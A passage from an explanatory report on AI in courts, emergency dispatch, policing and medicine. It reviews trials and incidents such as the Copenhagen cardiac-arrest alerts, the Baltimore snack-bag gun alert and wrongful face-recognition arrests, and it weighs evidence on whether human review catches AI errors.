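A separate reform, proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, covers machine output that parties offer as evidence in federal trials. An expert witness must use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts, but a party might avoid that test by submitting a machine's conclusion without calling an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same standard to the machine's output.

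Proposed Rule 707 is not in force. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, with hearings scheduled for January 2026 and comments due in February. It then needs approval from the Judicial Conference (the judiciary's policymaking body) and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. On the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

Even then, it would not address most of the problems described here. It would not apply to a judge's own research or to the cases lawyers cite, since neither is evidence. The Federal Rules of Evidence also generally do not apply to sentencing or bail hearings, so a federal judge could still watch a video like the one in Arizona, or read a risk score, without applying the new test.

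## What goes wrong when emergency services act on AI alerts?

An emergency dispatcher who doubts an AI alert has little time to check it, unlike a judge, who can look up a doubtful citation before ruling. The dispatcher has a frightened caller on the line and, if the alert is right, the patient's chance of survival is falling by the minute. A crew or police patrol may act within minutes on whatever the dispatcher passes on.

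### From the caller to the crew

Information often gets lost between the caller and the ambulance crew. The caller describes what is happening, a call-taker turns the description into a category and a priority, a dispatcher picks a vehicle, and the crew prepares on the way from a few lines of notes. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 US ambulance workers, and 19 described messages becoming distorted on the way to the crew. One said that dispatchers coded anything from a toe injury to an amputation as "injury major", and that several calls for abdominal pain had turned out to be cardiac arrests.

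AI is now used at most stages of emergency response. A March 2025 overview by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes call centres that use live transcription, automatic translation and alerts triggered by keywords. In New Orleans and elsewhere, AI translation reportedly helps staff process calls 70% faster because they no longer need an interpreter, but this also removes a person who might have noticed a misunderstanding.

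| Stage | What the software provides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the call | A transcript or translation | A missing "not" reverses the meaning |
| Recognising the problem | A keyword flag or a cardiac arrest alert | False alarms, or no alert for a real emergency |
| Setting priorities | An urgency score | The sicker patient waits longer |
| Assigning a vehicle | A suggested ambulance | The system lacks something the dispatcher knows, such as a blocked road |
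| Treating the patient | A protocol, dose or possible diagnosis | The answer rests on a mistyped weight |

The later steps depend on transcripts that can contain many errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published since 2021. In one of them, the best of three speech systems had a word error rate of 42%, meaning about 42 wrong, missing or added words for every 100 spoken. Another team reached 16% on simulated French calls after training its system on similar material. A dispatcher who reads the transcript to recover a missed address needs that address to be transcribed correctly, although software that only has to pick out a few telling words can tolerate many errors.

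Ambulance crews have rarely used AI at the patient's side so far. Hou's interviewees mostly used it for training and paperwork, and 19 of the 25 worried about its accuracy. They also worried about losing the connection in rural areas and about looking at a phone instead of the patient.

### What time pressure does to checking

Research that Hou and colleagues summarise suggests that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have had little time to look at the case beforehand. They are less likely to follow it blindly when they have enough time to consider it afterwards. Emergency workers often have too little time before or after, which is one reason US medical device regulators are stricter about software for time-critical decisions.

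In a simulated heart emergency, paramedics under high stress still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well, performed worse overall and remembered the case less well. Checking an AI output depends on remembering details and noticing when one does not fit, so stress probably impairs it more than it impairs drilled routines. Crews are more likely to carry out a check in a chaotic scene if they have practised it as a fixed step, such as reading a dose aloud to a partner, than if they have only been told to stay alert.

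People in a hurry can also protect themselves by ignoring the tool. Four of Hou's interviewees thought AI would take too long to use in the field, especially if they had to verify its answers elsewhere.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a dispatch centre receives 100,000 calls, of which 1,000 concern a cardiac arrest. Software with a sensitivity of 85% flags 850 of those. If its specificity is 97%, it correctly leaves 97% of the other 99,000 calls unflagged and wrongly flags the remaining 2,970. The share of alerts that are right is then

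850 / (850 + 2,970) ≈ 22%

The result depends heavily on how rare the emergency is and on small differences in specificity.

| Arrests per 100,000 calls | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 850 | 2,970 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 850 | 990 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 850 | 396 | 68% |
| 100 | 97% | 85 | 2,997 | 3% |

When nearly four in five alerts are false, dispatchers may start to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue. If they act on every alert instead, they send about 3.5 urgent responses to false alarms for each one to a real cardiac arrest, and those ambulances are unavailable to other patients.

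Omission errors are much harder to learn from. In the first row of the table, only 150 of the 96,180 unflagged calls are arrests, so a dispatcher who takes the absence of an alert to mean no arrest is right more than 99.8% of the time.

### What the Copenhagen alerts changed

Cardiac arrests were rarer in the Copenhagen trial than in this example, accounting for 1,110 of the 169,049 calls the software processed. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, but it detected 85% of the arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues then tested whether showing dispatchers the alerts helped them recognise the arrests the software had flagged.

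| Outcome for confirmed arrests | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arrests | 336 | 318 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.70 minutes | 1.71 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 208 (61.9%) | 206 (64.8%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, the software raised its alert about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, so the alert could have sped up recognition. But dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, which suggests that seeing the alert saved about two seconds.

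The trial's design limited how much the alerts could improve recognition of cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, based on the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier research. But the trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those arrests without help. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the observed difference of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial rules out a large improvement in recognition but not a modest one.

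In 22 cases, the dispatcher did not recognise a cardiac arrest even though the alert was on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues blame poor compliance and say they should have given dispatchers more training. But the dispatchers had reason to be sceptical. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. So when a dispatcher had not already treated the call as an arrest, the alert was right only about 3% of the time, compared with 17.8% overall. The overall figure includes many arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway.

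Whether those 28 journeys are worthwhile depends on what the city's ambulances would otherwise be doing. The extra journeys would have raised the number of urgent dispatches by only 2.7%, which a well-staffed service could probably handle. During a shortage, a false alarm could delay help for someone having a stroke.

Distrust is a more likely explanation than exhaustion, because there were probably too few alerts to overwhelm anyone. The software produced 5,847 in 16 months, about 12 a day for the whole centre, and the trial hid roughly half of them. A centre that added similar alerts for strokes, heart attacks and sepsis could face both distrust and exhaustion.

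When dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial saw no alert, they could not tell whether the software had found no sign of cardiac arrest, the trial had hidden the alert, or the server was down. Overloaded servers left about a quarter of all calls unprocessed.

Lee and colleagues review later evaluations of cardiac arrest software, which found similar accuracy. In one, the software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In another, it often missed arrests when callers gave misleading symptoms, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. The software may therefore help least when dispatchers most need it, because those calls are probably hard for them too. People in cardiac arrest may gasp in a way that a bystander mistakes for breathing.

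### Choosing which patient waits

A Swedish trial had more success with a different task, deciding which of two or more waiting patients gets the next free ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a tool for this task in two regions between 2021 and 2024. The EU AI Act lists this type of tool as high-risk.

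Nurses had already judged that all the patients needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens. When the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest predicted risk in a randomly chosen half of cases. The mark was red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses and could disregard the mark.

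The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs, as later measured by the crew or hospital, were the worst or tied for worst. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the tool nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

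Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the highest-scoring patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the tool's mark, compared with 54.0% when they could not. If they had followed the mark every time, accuracy would have been an estimated 72.2%, which is 3.9 percentage points higher than it was. That whole difference must come from the 19.1% of cases in which they departed from the mark, where the tool's choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. The dispatchers may have had good reasons that vital signs do not capture, although the trial excluded situations in which distance or conditions at the scene affected the decision.

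Colour-coding the model's confidence did not help dispatchers decide when to trust it. The patient the model scored highest had the worst vital signs in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Yet dispatchers followed the model's mark about equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%).

This is fragile evidence of a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, which means no effect, to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can make the result non-significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching the planned sample size, and some dispatchers may have repeated the randomisation in the hope of seeing a score. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high. The trial also did not test whether the tool saved lives.

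Staff may find it easier to use a ranking they have requested than an unsolicited warning, though the Swedish and Copenhagen trials differ in too many ways to prove it. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had to choose between patients, and one patient had to go first, so the tool could not raise a false alarm. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation and was usually false.

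Dispatchers may also use a tool less when the work gets harder. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that Israeli ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns vehicles less as events became more complex, although helping with complex events is a major reason for introducing such systems. Using it less may be wise if the system lacks facts that matter in a large accident, such as which road is blocked. But an agency that sees high overall use could wrongly conclude that the system is helping with its most difficult emergencies.

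*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) gives a reason general-purpose support may fit such work badly. The researchers watched staff at a specialist dispatch hub and identified three main steps, but calls moved between them in complicated ways. Software designed for calls that move straight from one step to the next would not match what these dispatchers do.

### The snack bag in Baltimore County

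On October 20, 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. They handcuffed and searched him and found only a Doritos bag, he told The Baltimore Banner. The alarm came from Omnilert, software that searches the school system's camera images for guns.

People had reviewed the alert and reached the right answer. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police.

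| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three safety officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived |

The three reviewers were the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police department. The facilitator helped cancel the alert about 17 minutes before officers from the same department arrived.

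The principal had received the original alert for information only and did not know it had been cancelled. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the video from a text message and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could hide the later cancellation message. The principal noticed that message only after talking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

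The officers were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", according to a police statement carried by ABC 17 News. An officer could not have known from that phrase that software had raised the alarm, or that three people had examined the image and rejected it. A cancelled computer alert had become a report of an armed suspect, the kind of distortion that Hou's ambulance crews complained about.

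The police defended their actions, WMAR-2 News reported, and the school system said at the time that the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert expressed regret. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The inspector general instead attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

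The software flagged an object and trained staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, so the claim that the system worked is fair in that narrow sense. But the district also chose to send unreviewed alerts to people outside the review process. It had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required the police. Because police are so rarely needed, anyone who calls them before the reviewers confirm an alert is very likely to send armed officers to an innocent person.

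The district retrained administrators and police in November and told principals to take concerns straight to the central safety office. The inspector general also recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. Changing the alerts seems more dependable than training, because a worried principal doesn't have to remember a procedure. For example, a cancellation that replaced the original image on every phone would have been hard to miss.

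Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, noting that the software does not consider race or gender. As with risk scores, though, software that does not consider race can still be biased, and testing for bias would require comparing false alert rates across groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white, which examining the software cannot answer.

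### Gunshot alerts

Gunshot detectors can send police to a location even when nobody has called them. The best-known American system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones and software to locate possible gunfire, and company staff listen to the recording before alerting police. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) examined about 50,000 such alerts from 17 months and found that police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 9.1% of them. The company replies that shots often leave no victim or shell casing, and says its system is 97% accurate. Both figures are hard to interpret, because police can find no evidence even when shots were fired, and the company's figure depends on police reporting errors that they often cannot detect.

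Responding to AI alerts can delay help for other emergencies. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, compared Chicago police districts before and after they adopted ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. Officers were dispatched to ordinary emergency calls about a minute later and arrived about two minutes later, apparently because alerts were taking up their time. A study of 68 large US counties by Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021) found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests, though finding a wounded person faster could still save a life without showing up in county figures. Chicago's inspector general also found that some officers cited the frequency of past alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search someone, so a doubtful alert could affect people who were nowhere near it.

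### Face-recognition leads

Police who use face recognition usually have more time to check, but they don't always take it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop's camera. Investigators had shown a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. This was a poor check because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in that video. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches, and found that police had often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. Agencies and vendors generally describe a match as a lead that needs independent evidence. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff in a later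 case, their chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up.

### AI-drafted police reports

AI can also write the official account of what happened. Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in 2024, turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. Axon says that officers must fill in marked gaps and approve the text. Some errors are easy to spot. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. A plausible but wrong sentence about who shouted first would be more dangerous, especially if the officer's memory then shifted to match it. Checking also takes time, and in a randomised trial in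 Manchester, New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found that AI drafting did not make report writing faster. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so a defence lawyer could not see which words came from the software. California has since required police to keep the first draft and disclose that AI helped write the report.

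## Does human review catch the errors, and what makes it work better?

Police departments rely on the officer who signs an AI-drafted report to correct its errors, and courts, clinics and dispatch centres rely on similar checks. Experiments suggest that these checks only partly work. People usually do better with an AI than without one. But when the AI is better at the task than they are, they tend to do worse than it would alone, because they reject more of its correct outputs than wrong ones.

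### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

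The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One study in the review shows this contrast across different tasks, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI for each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
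| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. Their guess fits the mammography experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still,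 the two reviews share almost no studies and reach similar results, so the pattern probably isn't limited to older tools.

The evidence on clinicians is much thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that gave a combined score for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians with a language model scored 4.88 percentage points higher. But a new study's result would probably fall somewhere between 32 points lower and 41 points higher, a range too wide to guide a hospital.

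Reviewers can also doubt an output and still accept it. In a small pilot, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly from nursing, reported less trust in the AI's wrong recommendations than in its right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require, so the policies prevent little harm. Green also argues that the promise of human review makes faulty tools look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have repaired or rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line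 worker who had no say in the design.

Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but answered critics by saying it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*. There is no reason to use a risk score if it may only support a sentence that the judge would have imposed anyway. But if the score may change the sentence, its errors matter, and telling judges to use their discretion does not remove those errors.

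Green's proposal would leave people in the process but require an agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

People checked badly in most of the experiments, but there are exceptions to this claim. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and Riley cites research suggesting that caseworkers' overrides can improve accuracy and narrow racial gaps. The claim about false reassurance is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools agencies would have turned down without that reassurance. Utah defended the Doctronic pilot by citing a physician review that later phases would scale back, which is at least consistent with the claim. Green's proposal does not require settling either claim, since an agency with good reviewers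 could show that they are good.

### What a reviewer adds besides accuracy

Pooled accuracy scores measure only part of what a reviewer is meant to do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest level, a person can take over when the system fails, as dispatchers in Copenhagen had to when their system's servers were overloaded. At the middle level, the person spots errors, and at the highest, the person and AI together outperform either alone. The meta-analyses test only the highest level, so a reviewer who falls short of it may still prevent serious harm.

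People also have information that the software lacks. A doctor, for example, can see that a patient looks worse than the notes suggest. Green accepts this argument in principle, because a fixed rule can't adapt to circumstances its designers didn't foresee. But extra information improves a decision only if the person uses it well, as the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed to.

A person can also be questioned. The English prosecutor who relied on *R v J* had to explain herself to the High Court. Eric Loomis, however, could not find out how COMPAS had produced his risk rating. A person's explanation may still be incomplete, because people often don't notice that an output has influenced them.

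The last argument is that people can appeal against a human decision. An appeal requires someone with the authority to change the outcome, but it doesn't require anyone to have checked the output beforehand. Green points out that a right to human review after the event puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may lack the money or knowledge to use it. An appeal is therefore a weak substitute for catching the error in time. A reviewer who lacks the power to act also helps little. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

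### Which term each remedy should change

The reliance formula gives a way to compare remedies by their effect on *q*, the AI's accuracy, and on *a* and *b*, the person's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong:

*T* = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*

A change that makes people more sceptical will usually raise *b* and lower *a*. Whether this improves decisions depends on *q*, so the same change can help when the tool is poor and do harm when it is good.

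| Remedy | Term it should raise | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | *b* | Vignettes (short written cases); clinic coaching has raised the use of good advice |
| Explanations | *b* | Vignettes, archived scans and laboratory tasks |
| Displayed confidence | *a* and *b* | Vignettes, online tasks and one trial in live ambulance dispatch |
| Recording one's own view first | *b* | Vignettes and online tasks only |
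| Evidence without a recommendation | *b* | Vignettes only |
| Limits on overrides | *a* | Estimates from past bail cases |
| Monitoring outcomes | *q*, and later *a* and *b* | Observation of tools in use |

Most studies of human review use vignettes because researchers can safely plant errors in them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research in general for being mostly conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

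### Training and explanations

Training should raise *b* by teaching people where a tool fails, but in the first Pakistani trial, wrong advice still lowered scores after twenty hours of training. Green also cites older research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Training may raise *a* more, as Penda Health's coaching in Nairobi suggests. That coaching targeted one visible habit and included feedback, which general lessons about AI seldom provide.

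Biased models misled even clinicians who saw heat maps, although explanations should raise *b* by exposing bad reasons. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people check an answer when checking is worth the effort. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance across five studies with 731 participants only when checking took less work than solving the task from scratch. A link to the page of a judgment that contains a quotation makes checking that easy, but checking three paragraphs of fluent medical reasoning probably takes at least as much work as reasoning through the case independently.

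The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 update people improved more over working alone when the AI's outputs came with explanations. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways. If explanations only make people accept more outputs, *a* rises and *b* falls, which looks like a gain whenever the AI is mostly right. The newer finding could therefore hold even if explanations make wrong outputs more persuasive.

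### A traffic light for doctors

Showing how confident an AI is in an output often does little to help people accept strong outputs and question weak ones. Swedish ambulance dispatchers followed outputs marked high-confidence about as often as those marked low-confidence, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing confidence.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues had more success in Pakistan with a different kind of signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had been trained in language models, for at least 10 hours according to the registry entry *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance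 on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

A randomly chosen group of physicians also received two cues. The first, an anchor, stated how accurately ChatGPT performs on benchmark tests and was meant to give physicians realistic expectations. The second showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating and traffic light were based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families, so they did not depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answers. Reviewers scored the physicians' answers against an expert rubric without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

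The abstract gives only this overall difference for the six cases, with no separate figure for the three where the advice was correct. If each case counts equally, the effects on cases with correct and wrong advice must average 7.6 points, so any loss where the advice was correct implies a larger gain where it was wrong. The table shows some possible combinations and what each would mean in a clinic where 5% of the advice is wrong, close to the share of red alerts that experts faulted in Nairobi.

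| Effect on sound cases | Implied effect on flawed cases | Net effect if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +12.2 points | +3.5 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +0.8 points |
| −1 point | +16.2 points | −0.1 points |
| −3 points | +18.2 points | −1.9 points |

A method that clearly helped in the trial could do nothing in ordinary use, or even some harm, if the cues made physicians even slightly too suspicious of good advice. But the benefit could be much larger than the bottom rows suggest if the green lights also reassured physicians who would otherwise have rejected good advice.

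Physicians got the anchor and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and the light would then turn green beside a wrong diagnosis. Even so, this is the most promising result for any confidence display covered here, and a clinic could add such a check without changing how its doctors work.

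### Deciding before seeing the output

People can't anchor on an AI answer they haven't seen, so having them record their own view first should raise *b*. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* notes that cognitive forcing also made people rely less on correct outputs.

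Many experiments can't detect that drawback. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had laypeople in Spain judge simulated criminal cases and found that wrong AI support reduced accuracy more when people saw it before giving their own judgment. The comparison used a case where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show how the order affects accuracy when the AI is right.

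Everett and colleagues' trial, which also used vignettes, tested a model that was usually right. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

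*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives values for both terms. 86 online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, they saw the AI's prediction beside the faces. In another, they decided first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them.

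| Share of all decisions | Prediction beside the faces | Decide first, see disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct prediction | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Saw a wrong prediction and agreed with it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake independently, so saw no advice | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| Total errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Deciding first raised *a* from 0.94 to 0.96 but lowered *b* from 0.72 to 0.62, the opposite of what it should do. Participants followed wrong advice less often when they saw it, but when they and the AI made the same mistake, nothing prompted a second look. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A border force that adopted this design would want another check on cases where the officer and the software agree.

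Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants in which three versions of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased advice. No study here used real cases to compare deciding before seeing the AI's output with deciding after. Penda's clinicians usually decide first, but the Nairobi studies compared that arrangement with working without AI.

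Recording a reviewer's first view also helps show whether they agree with a tool or merely defer to it. In Catalonia, officials see how a tool called RisCanvi rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, then confirm or change the rating. Agudo and colleagues report that the officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time. Only about 18% of the prisoners it rates high-risk go on to reoffend. Without a record of what the officials thought beforehand, nobody can tell how much of their agreement is deference.

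### Evidence without a recommendation

Another way to reduce a flawed model's influence is to have it flag risks without recommending an action. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an experiment in which clinicians and non-experts read about mental health emergencies and chose between medical help and the police. Some got advice from a model biased against Black and Muslim people. They followed the model's bias when it recommended an action, but when it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed close to those of people who got no advice.

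A flag lets the person choose how to respond and avoids the hidden weighing of harms in a recommendation like "cash bond." But flags also persuade people less when the AI is right. Kentucky judges required money bail less often once the risk level came with a recommendation to release. Removing recommendations makes most sense where the tool's errors are serious or unevenly spread across groups.

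### Overrides and outcomes

Limits on overrides should raise *a*, because people would reject fewer correct outputs, but they lower *b*, because people would also correct fewer wrong ones. In a yes-or-no decision, a complete ban sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, so *T* equals *q* and the reviewer adds nothing. The mid-Atlantic bail results favour some limit, while the Dane County bail results count against one. Neither study tested a limit in a working court.

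A court could take the less drastic step of auditing a sample of overrides, comparing them with later events and giving more latitude to judges whose overrides turn out well. But this would miss the pretrial officers who, as Riley found, change a score's inputs instead of formally overriding it, and stricter audits could push more officers to do so. It would also miss every case in which someone accepted a wrong output, so the audit needs to sample agreements too.

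Outcome monitoring should raise *q* by showing when to repair or withdraw a tool. Gaube and colleagues assign this work to separate layers of oversight above the person handling the case, where developers watch for declining performance and compliance staff enforce the rules. A doctor who sees one odd result a month can't detect a pattern that a few thousand results would reveal.

The monitoring has to be local, because *q* can depend on who operates the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI-assisted ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The accuracy of biopsy recommendations did not improve (69.8% before the AI's input and 69.2% after). Five patients are too few to generalise from, but a hospital that relied on the manufacturer's average could badly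 misjudge its own results.

The same review proposes that clinics record the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, and count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A clinic could estimate *q*, *a* and *b* from its own patients by combining these records with later test results that establish the correct diagnosis.

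## Are laypeople misled more than professionals?

In experiments, laypeople have gained less from AI than doctors have. But much of that shortfall comes from good advice that users never received or didn't act on, so it does not show that a given wrong answer is more likely to mislead a layperson than a doctor. Outside experiments, a clinic can record how often its doctors accept wrong advice, but there is no such record when someone asks a chatbot about chest pain at home, and usually nobody reviews the answer.

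### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults one or two medical scenarios each from a set of ten written by three doctors. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and naming any of them counted as correct.

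Three randomly assigned groups used a language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also tested the models without human users.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
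| Named a relevant condition while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in more than 40% of cases, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

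The chatbots left people with a poorer idea of what might be wrong, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all responses were right, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. Following the models exactly would have helped only a limited amount, since on their own they chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases.

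### Where the conversations broke down

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% when given just a participant's description. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 35% of cases, so the larger drop came after the model had named one.

Missing facts partly explain the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for what a patient leaves out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients, in which doctors used the referral letter and the patient's history to make a diagnosis that matched the final one in 66 cases.

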